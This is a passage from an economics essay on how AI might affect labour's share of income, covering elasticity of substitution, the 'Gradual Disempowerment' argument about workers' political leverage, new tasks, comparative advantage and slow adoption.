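labour share = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × k^((σ − 1)/σ))

where σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.5, the power is −1, so a 25-fold increase in capital gives 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/25), or 97%. With σ at 2, the power is one half, and the same increase gives 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 5), or 23%.

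| Capital per worker | Labour share, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Labour share, σ = 2 | Wage, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100 | 60% | 100 |
| 4 | 86% | 204 | 43% | 140 |
| 25 | 97% | 264 | 23% | 260 |
| 100 | 99% | 274 | 13% | 460 |

The return on capital also depends on σ. If it starts at 10% and σ is 0.5, a fourfold increase in capital cuts it to 1.3%, so investors would stop building long before they reached the lower rows. If σ is 2, the return is still 7% after the same increase and never falls below 4%, however much they build, so owners can keep accumulating capital and nothing in the model restores labour's share.

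Wages nevertheless rise in both cases, and once capital has grown a hundredfold, they are higher when the elasticity is above one. Workers therefore need not become poorer in an economy where capital easily replaces labour. They receive a small share of a much larger total income, most of which goes to the owners of the machines. In the task model, however, wages can fall if machines also take over tasks faster than productivity rises.

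Most evidence from the past puts the elasticity below one. In 2022 Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 published estimates, which averaged 0.9. After they corrected for flawed methods and for journals' preference for certain results, the average fell to 0.3. But those estimates cover lorries, looms and office computers, which needed people to run them, so they don't measure the elasticity for machines that run themselves. The payroll data are mixed, with employment falling where AI does people's tasks and holding up where it helps people do them. Even with very capable AI, the elasticity for the whole economy might stay below one if some essential tasks still needed people, because those people would become the scarce input.

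### Political leverage that came from being needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people depend on being needed for more than their wages. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to treat ordinary people reasonably well, whatever their intentions. If AI does the same work more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to rely on it instead. People may keep their votes, but a government that raises its revenue from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring voters. Owners of AI can also spend part of their growing income on changing the rules in their favour. All of this could happen without an AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

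According to this argument, both explanations for how workers got their share depend on demand for their work. One is that employers competed for workers, and the other is that workers used unions and votes. A strike works only if the employer loses something when people stop working. The Chinese garment workers had little political power but gained because factories wanted more of them. If neither employers nor the state needed people's work, both mechanisms would fail, and evidence that one of them worked in the past would be little reason to expect workers to share in future gains.

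History contains exceptions. Retired people have no work to withdraw, yet every rich democracy pays them pensions. Norway's government receives large sums from oil, which takes few people to produce, and saves much of the money in a public fund. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and many governments elsewhere have used oil revenue to avoid depending on their citizens. The Swing riots suggest that people can also gain leverage by causing trouble. Governments at the time needed soldiers to stop riots, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink as well.

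Pensions and public funds suggest that people who aren't needed for production can still keep a share of income if they secured the right to it beforehand. This seriously limits the argument, though pensioners have always lived alongside a majority of voters who work and expect to grow old themselves. There is no historical case of a whole population whose work had lost its value.

### New tasks, comparative advantage and slow adoption

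Economists who doubt that people will stop being needed point first to new tasks, which created work after many earlier machines were introduced. Some chatbot users in the Danish survey have already taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, such as checking what it has written or drawing up rules for using it. The share is about 8% where employers do nothing to promote AI and about 17% where they do.

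SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes an American survey of 1,250 workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% (roughly 38 people) said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% (roughly 75) said they had found a job that did not exist before AI. The survey probably misses the main harm in the payroll data, because graduates who were never hired could not report losing a job.

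New tasks help workers only while people do them better than machines. An automatic telephone exchange could not type, so offices that needed typists in the 1920s had to hire people. A general AI system, however, may be able to learn a new task about as soon as someone invents it. People check AI's work today because it still makes mistakes that they can catch, but they may have less checking to do as AI improves.

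Comparative advantage is a more general reply. Suppose a robot does thirty times as much programming in an hour as a person, but only twice as much care work. While robots are scarce, their owners will use them for programming and leave care to people. If a robot costs £40 an hour to rent, a carer who does half as much can charge up to £20. People keep their jobs in this example even though the robot is better at both kinds of work.

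The wage, however, depends on the robot's price. If robots become so plentiful that one rents for £4 an hour, nobody will pay the carer more than £2 for the same work. Comparative advantage ensures that people have useful work, but not that the pay covers food and rent. Prices would fall too, so £2 would buy more than it does now, but probably not much more housing where land is scarce. People may also prefer human carers, teachers and musicians, and pay extra for them. That would protect some wages for as long as the customers had incomes themselves.

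Slow adoption makes these dangers less urgent. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The switch to dial telephones took American cities more than twenty years. A change that slow can let older workers retire from a trade while young people choose a different one, as in English bootmaking. However, AI needs no construction at each workplace, and its price is falling far faster than the prices of earlier machines did, so cost is unlikely to delay it for long. Firms may wait for other reasons, such as legal liability, poor records or a lack of trust in the results.

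Delay alone does not change where the process ends, but it would still be valuable if Kulveit and colleagues are right. Workers could use the time to win a lasting claim on income from capital, through taxes or public ownership of shares, while employers and governments still need them.
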